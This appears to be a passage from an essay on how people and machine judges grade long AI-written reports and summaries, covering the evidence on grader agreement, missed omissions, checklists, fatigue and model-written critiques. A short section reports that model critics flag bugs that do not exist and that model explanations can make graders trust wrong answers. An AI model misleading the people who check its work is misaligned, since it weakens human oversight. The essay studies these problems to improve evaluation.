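*LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of grading summaries of about 200 words for faithfulness, meaning whether the source supports them. Graders either gave the whole summary one rating or marked each clause as faithful or not, and the share of faithful clauses became the summary's score. Three people graded each summary by each method. On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation between graders' scores for a summary averaged 14.0 points with whole-summary ratings and 7.8 with clause-by-clause marking.

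Much of that improvement could be arithmetic. Suppose a summary has 25 clauses, and graders who never open the source call each clause faithful with a probability of 80%. The standard deviation of their scores will be

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 25) = 0.08

or 8 points out of 100. Averaging many small judgments brings scores together even when the judgments are worthless.

A smaller experiment by Krishna and colleagues does measure sensitivity. They altered 50 clauses, for example by adding a negation, and adjusted the surrounding text so that each summary still made sense. Graders then judged these clauses and 50 unaltered ones against the source, and were right 93% of the time. Even if every mistake was a missed error, the graders caught 86% of the altered clauses.

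That is far better than the BMJ's reviewers did, who found about a third of the major errors. But Krishna's graders had the source and knew which clause to check. The experiment shows that people can catch most inserted errors when they check one short claim at a time against a source. We can't tell how much the format helped, because no group looked for the same errors while grading whole summaries.

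In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) asked whether the advantage extends beyond factual accuracy. Six physicians graded 300 short answers to patients' questions, written by doctors, GPT-4 or Llama 3.1. They graded some answers whole and others one sentence at a time, up to six sentences per answer. The table gives their agreement as Randolph's kappa. The sentence column has two figures because the researchers combined the ratings in two ways.

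| Quality graded | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90, 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32, 0.29 |
| Communicating risks | 0.24 | 0.43, 0.27 |

Grading sentence by sentence raised agreement on correctness but lowered it on relevance, which depends on the whole answer. Agreement on risks was low either way. To judge whether an answer gives enough warning, a grader has to think of warnings the answer leaves out.

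Even the 0.90 for correctness says little about sensitivity. Randolph's kappa sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of labels, however lopsided the labels are. The physicians rated nearly every sentence correct, with average scores between 0.93 and 0.99 out of 1. Graders who picked "correct" at random 97% of the time would agree on about 94% of sentences. With three labels, that gives a kappa of

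(0.94 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.91

Sentence grading also misses omissions. If a report's score is the share of its sentences that are correct, deleting the contrary trial from the phone-ban report would not lower a perfect score.

This complicates another of Bologna and colleagues' findings. The doctors' answers, which were shorter than the models', scored 0.78 for correctness when graded whole and 0.99 when graded sentence by sentence. GPT-4's score rose only from 0.92 to 0.98, and Llama's stayed at 0.93. The researchers suspect that length had made the models' answers look better and that sentence grading removed this advantage. But the physicians who graded the answers may also have marked the short ones down for omissions, in which case sentence grading hid a real weakness. Control pairs that differ only in length would help show which explanation is right.

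### Grading only part of the text

Grading sentence by sentence took Bologna and colleagues' physicians about 460 seconds per answer, compared with 239 for grading the answer as a whole. Grading three sentences instead of six cut the work by about half, and the scores correlated above 0.8 with the full ones. Some of that correlation is automatic because the three sentences were among the six. Krishna and colleagues found something similar when graders judged half the clauses in a summary, though the spread between graders grew by 30% to 40%.

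Partial grading is a reasonable way to estimate how often a system makes errors, but a poor way to find a single serious one. If a 100-sentence report contains one false statement and a grader checks a random half of the sentences, the grader has a 50% chance of missing the false statement because they never read it. A grader who recognizes 90% of the errors they read would catch it 45% of the time. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that partial grading may miss problems in summaries with very few errors. They considered this a minor concern in 2023 because the summaries they studied had many errors, but it matters more with stronger models.

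### Separate scores for separate qualities

A team can also have graders read the whole answer but grade each quality separately. *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023) collected experts' reasons for preferring one long answer to another. The experts weighed qualities that can conflict, such as completeness and conciseness, and the researchers concluded that a single overall score isn't meaningful.

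In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), five experts, four of them computer scientists, ranked sets of three research reports on computer science questions. Each set took 45 to 50 minutes, and the experts agreed with one another only 55% of the time. The researchers recommend using overall rankings to compare systems across many reports, and separate judgments to find what is wrong with a report. These separate judgments include marking irrelevant passages, checking whether citations support five to eight central claims, and rating whether the report covered everything the expert expected.

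Graders can use that last question to record an omission, but it doesn't help them notice one. Hwang and colleagues didn't plant any omissions to test whether it would.

Separate scores can also reveal a problem that doesn't affect the verdict. In a study by Adams and colleagues, 92 police supervisors evaluated 80 reports without knowing which ones involved AI. The supervisors averaged almost 22 years' experience in approving reports. According to the ACLU, a civil liberties group that opposes such tools, officers had drafted 20 of the reports with Draft One, which works from body-camera transcripts.

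The supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports less accurate, enough to move a typical report from the 50th percentile to the 36th. They also rated these reports less complete, which is plausible because a transcript leaves out anything an officer saw but nobody mentioned. Yet they approved about 22% of each kind of report.

In the previous section's model of normally distributed impressions, the 36th percentile is 0.36 standard deviations below average. If approval had depended only on perceived accuracy, supervisors who approved 22% of conventional reports would therefore have approved about 13% of the AI-assisted ones.

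The study was too small to rule that out. With 354 evaluations, and assuming a quarter were of AI-assisted reports, the difference in approval rates has a margin of error of about 10 points. The accuracy result is also fairly weak, since accuracy was one of six scores and its p-value was 0.038. All six scores were lower for the AI-assisted reports, but the same supervisors gave all six, so they aren't six independent signs of a problem.

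If graders record a weakness but ignore it in their verdict, the team can easily add a rule that a low score for accuracy or completeness blocks approval. The rule wouldn't help graders notice more weaknesses, but their final grades would better reflect the ones they notice. The team should first test it on intact and edited reports, because it could simply fail more of both.

### Experts and crowdworkers

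Researchers have doubted crowdworkers' grades of long text for some years, though most of their studies didn't use planted flaws. In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (2021), the graders, mainly computer science students, said they often didn't know the subjects of the answers and found paragraph-length answers hard to judge. *COMPASS* (2022) describes an experiment by Ippolito and colleagues in which a model filled in a missing passage in stories. One question in 11 was a check on the crowdworkers, and the average worker did little better than chance on these checks.

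*Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation methods, cites two more warnings. Clark and colleagues found that crowdworkers tended to judge generated text by form rather than content. Karpinska and colleagues needed experts such as English teachers to tell human writing from a model's, though this is only indirect evidence about grading quality.

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) had professional translators mark individual errors in translations while seeing the whole document. Their marks clearly separated human translations from machine ones but correlated poorly with crowdworkers' scores. This cast doubt on conclusions that earlier researchers had drawn from crowdworkers' scores.

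The method has since become a standard for testing automatic translation scores. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports grader agreement of 0.58 for English to German and 0.41 for Chinese to English, and calls this significantly better than agreement on overall scores. The clear separation of human from machine translations is better evidence of sensitivity than those figures, if the human translations really were better.

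The strongest evidence that expertise improves discrimination comes from Shen and colleagues' experiment, in which senior radiologists caught far more omissions than residents did and nobody raised many false alarms. Still, most of the physicians in Biro's study missed each of the flawed drafts. Knowledge of the exact subject probably matters more than a general qualification. Hwang and colleagues had experts grade answers both to questions they had chosen or written themselves and to questions assigned at random, and found that depth of expertise affected the grades.

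Some teams require graders to pass a qualifying test. In *LFQA-E* (2024), graders had to reach 90% consistency on 35 items that the researchers had already graded. Such a test selects people who grade as the researchers do. If the items were test pairs with known flaws, it would select people who notice the flaws.

### Do graders get worse after 30 judgments?

In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), participants read short news texts and judged whether a person or a machine had written each one and whether the news was real or fake. Accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 judgments and fell after about 30, when participants increasingly answered "fake". The researchers attribute the fall to fatigue.

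This is weak evidence about grading, partly because the task was different. The decline appears in a moving average, without a statistical test. Half the participants made between 6 and 22 judgments, so fewer than a quarter reached 30, and those who did may have differed from the rest. The reported counts are also inconsistent, since 1,054 participants making at least 5 judgments each would give at least 5,270 judgments, but the paper reports 2,318. The move towards "fake" may also be a change in strictness, not sensitivity.

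A similar study, *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), found no decline over a session. People judged which of two documents seemed more human. They chose the control group's document 45.9% of the time in the first third of their sessions, 45.7% in the middle third and 46.0% in the last.

A limit of 30 comparisons couldn't transfer directly to research reports, because 30 would take about 24 hours at the pace of Hwang and colleagues' experts. A team can look for fatigue in its own data by plotting the hit rate (flags on edited reports) and the false-alarm rate (flags on intact reports) against the time since a grader's last break. If both rates fall, the grader has become more lenient. If only the hit rate falls, the grader is missing more flaws and probably needs shorter sessions.

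In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, people who answered within 10.6 seconds chose almost evenly between the documents, while slower readers showed more of a preference. But participants chose how long to read, so the slower readers may simply have cared more. A minimum reading time would at least stop graders from scoring reports before they've had time to read them, though they could still spend that time doing something else.

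### Listing the needed points first

"Is anything missing?" is a hard question because it has no natural end. A list of needed points replaces it with several questions that have answers. Before anyone opens the report, someone who knows the research writes down what a good report must cover:

- a large trial in which a ban made no difference
- whether schools with bans already had better results
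- how long the most favorable study lasted
- pupils who need a phone for medical reasons

The grader looks for each point and marks it as present, partly present or absent. They now only have to recognize whether the report discusses the trial, rather than think of the trial themselves.

Most of the evidence that this helps comes from machine judges. Fox and colleagues tested eight simple designs for a judge that reads a consultation transcript and a clinical note. The judges scored notes with added or altered content below the intact version in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. For notes with an omission, the figure was only 50% to 63%, where 50% is chance.

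Asking judges to check for completeness mostly made them flag more notes. The table shows how often judges flagged single notes with an omission, how often they flagged single intact notes, and the d-prime calculated from those two rates.

| What the judge did | Notes with an omission flagged | Intact notes flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave one verdict on whether the transcript supports the note | 9.6% | 8.9% | 0.0 |
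| Gave one verdict on support and completeness | 40.3% | 31.8% | 0.2 |
| Checked each listed fact, flagged the note if a critical one was absent | 24.6% | 2.7% | 1.2 |
| Checked each listed fact, flagged the note if a critical or supporting one was absent | 59.0% | 35.7% | 0.6 |

The second judge catches more omissions than the third but is much less sensitive, because it also flags nearly a third of the intact notes. The third judge's false-alarm rate is based on only 3 false alarms in 112 notes, and it still misses three quarters of the omissions. When a single prompt told the model to list the facts and then check them, with room to reason, it caught 36.9% of the omissions with a false-alarm rate of 6.2%.

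Most of the improvement came from having the judge answer separately for each fact on the list. Its accuracy on pairs rose from 57% to 63% when it received the list but still gave one overall score, and to 79% when it gave a separate answer for every fact. If people respond in the same way, graders who read a checklist and then give an overall impression will miss most of the benefit.

How the answers are combined into a grade also matters. If a report misses one point on a list of 40, its average falls by only 2.5 percentage points, even if that point would change the reader's decision. Disagreements about minor points can easily hide such a small drop. Fox and colleagues compared two ways of using the same answers on one set of notes. Flagging notes that lacked any critical fact caught 20.6% of omissions, while flagging notes with a low average caught 7.6%, both with 2.1% false alarms.

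The list should therefore be short. One method checked about 62 facts per consultation, including many that no real note would record, and its rule flagged 98.7% of intact notes. Its underlying scores still ranked notes well, but with such a list, a grader who failed every report with a gap would fail almost all of them.

The two better methods rarely caught a deletion when the note fully restated the deleted fact elsewhere. The rule based on critical facts caught none of these cases, and the single prompt caught 4 of 57. For a research report, not flagging such deletions may be the right result, because the report still makes the point.

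### Who should write the list?

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) made the task easier than Fox and colleagues did by showing models both the original and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed. The models had to say what was missing from poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. The best model averaged an F1 of 71%. When the researchers inserted lines instead, all three models they tested scored about 99% on poems and at least 86% on code.

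Putting a marker wherever a line was missing raised scores by 35.7% on average, but real reports have no such markers. The models date from the first half of 2025, and ordinary file-comparison software can do the task perfectly, so the scores are weak evidence of what machines can do now. Even so, a model could miss many gaps when it had the complete original to compare against.

If a model writes the list of needed points, it may miss some. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, compared how well models judged whether an item belonged in a set with how well they listed the whole set. In one task, models saw a short list of words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". The largest model in the main comparison had an F1 of 0.77 when judging words one at a time, but only 0.48 when listing every word that fit.

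Chen and colleagues also planted mistakes in answer keys and had models review them. The models detected wrongly included answers six to seven times as often as missing ones. After subtracting false alarms on correct keys, the detection rate was 30 percentage points for wrongly included answers and 9 for missing ones, though the 95% interval for missing answers (−1 to 20) includes zero. A second model asked to check a checklist may therefore approve one that lacks an important point.

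Most of these models had to answer without reasoning first. When GPT-5.1 could reason, its disadvantage in listing almost disappeared on tasks with simple rules. There is no simple rule for deciding which trials a report on phone bans needs to mention, so an expert should still check the list against the research.

### Has anyone tested lists on people?

In *LFQA-E*, graders first extracted the key information from a reference answer, then checked whether two other answers contained it. This shows that people can follow the procedure, but not that they notice more with it than they would without it.

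The nearest comparison, though a loose one, is from Bedi and colleagues' study, in which clinicians came closer to the answer key when they checked the source sentence by sentence. Measuring the benefit of a list would require giving graders the same deletion pairs with and without one, and none of these studies did that.

There is reason to expect a different result for people. Biro's physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, so people may not share the machines' particular weakness with omissions. If people's main problem is inattention, a list could still help by making them look, and it might also help them catch inserted errors. But it could also narrow their attention. Becker and colleagues' students got no better at finding a letter that the researchers hadn't seeded, and graders with a list may overlook flaws that aren't on it. A test should therefore include some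 flaws that the list doesn't mention.

### Critiques and highlights

A model can also help graders by pointing out possible flaws. Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with summaries in 2022, and McAleese and colleagues tried it with code in 2024. Both found that model-written critiques could help people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, but the models that critiqued code also reported bugs that didn't exist.

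False reports like these can cancel the benefit. Suppose Grader A from the previous section also accepts every flag from a machine critic whose mistakes are independent of A's. In the table, the critics are two of Fox and colleagues' judges.

| | Flawed reports flagged | Sound reports flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A alone | 45% | 20% | 0.72 |
| With a critic that flags 24.6% of flawed and 2.7% of sound reports | 59% | 22% | 0.98 |
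| With a critic that flags 40.3% of flawed and 31.8% of sound reports | 67% | 45% | 0.56 |

The second critic helps A catch more flaws but makes A less sensitive. Real graders could do better by checking each flag and rejecting the false ones, if the flags are easy to check.

MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* describes an experiment at the consulting firm Accenture in which business researchers wrote company summaries with the help of ChatGPT's output. Some saw colored highlights on likely errors and a note below the output listing information from the prompt that the output had left out. People without highlights detected 17% of omissions, while those with highlights for errors and omissions detected 54%. A third group, who also saw highlights on text that was probably correct, detected 48% and took significantly longer than people without highlights.

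People helped produce those highlights, so an automatic tool might do worse. The article also gives no false-alarm rate, so the extra catches don't necessarily mean better discrimination. Bedi and colleagues' fully automatic flags had a much smaller effect, which could have been due to chance.

Highlighting relevant source passages may do little to improve a careful grader's accuracy. In their experiment with altered clauses, Krishna and colleagues highlighted the source sentences most relevant to each clause. Graders were 92% accurate with highlights and 93% without, even when the researchers had chosen the sentences by hand. The highlights did speed up grading for the first five clauses of each summary, from about 116 seconds per clause to 60 with the hand-picked sentences. After that, graders knew the source well enough not to need them. Graders in the main study said that automatic highlights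 were least useful when a summary was poor.

Explanations from the model that wrote the answer help even less. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), 19 students judged whether answers to competition mathematics problems were right. They were correct 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's reasoning. With about 150 judgments in each condition, the true effect could range from a gain of roughly 6 points to a loss of 11. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that explanations made people rely more on answers, whether right or wrong.

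Machine judges that answered without reasoning gained much more, rising from 55% to 85%. Zhu and colleagues infer that an explanation helps most when it tells readers something they couldn't have worked out alone. Human graders of difficult research reports may benefit from such explanations, but they are also the people a convincing false one could most easily mislead.

Zhu and colleagues then tried to improve the explanations, using machine judges to measure the effect. Rewording them didn't reliably help, but it did help to add outside information, such as the results of a fact-check or contradictions between several attempts at the same problem. A critique of the phone-ban report should likewise name the missing trial and link to it, rather than just call the report one-sided. The grader can then open the trial, check that the report never discusses it, and decide whether the omission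 matters.
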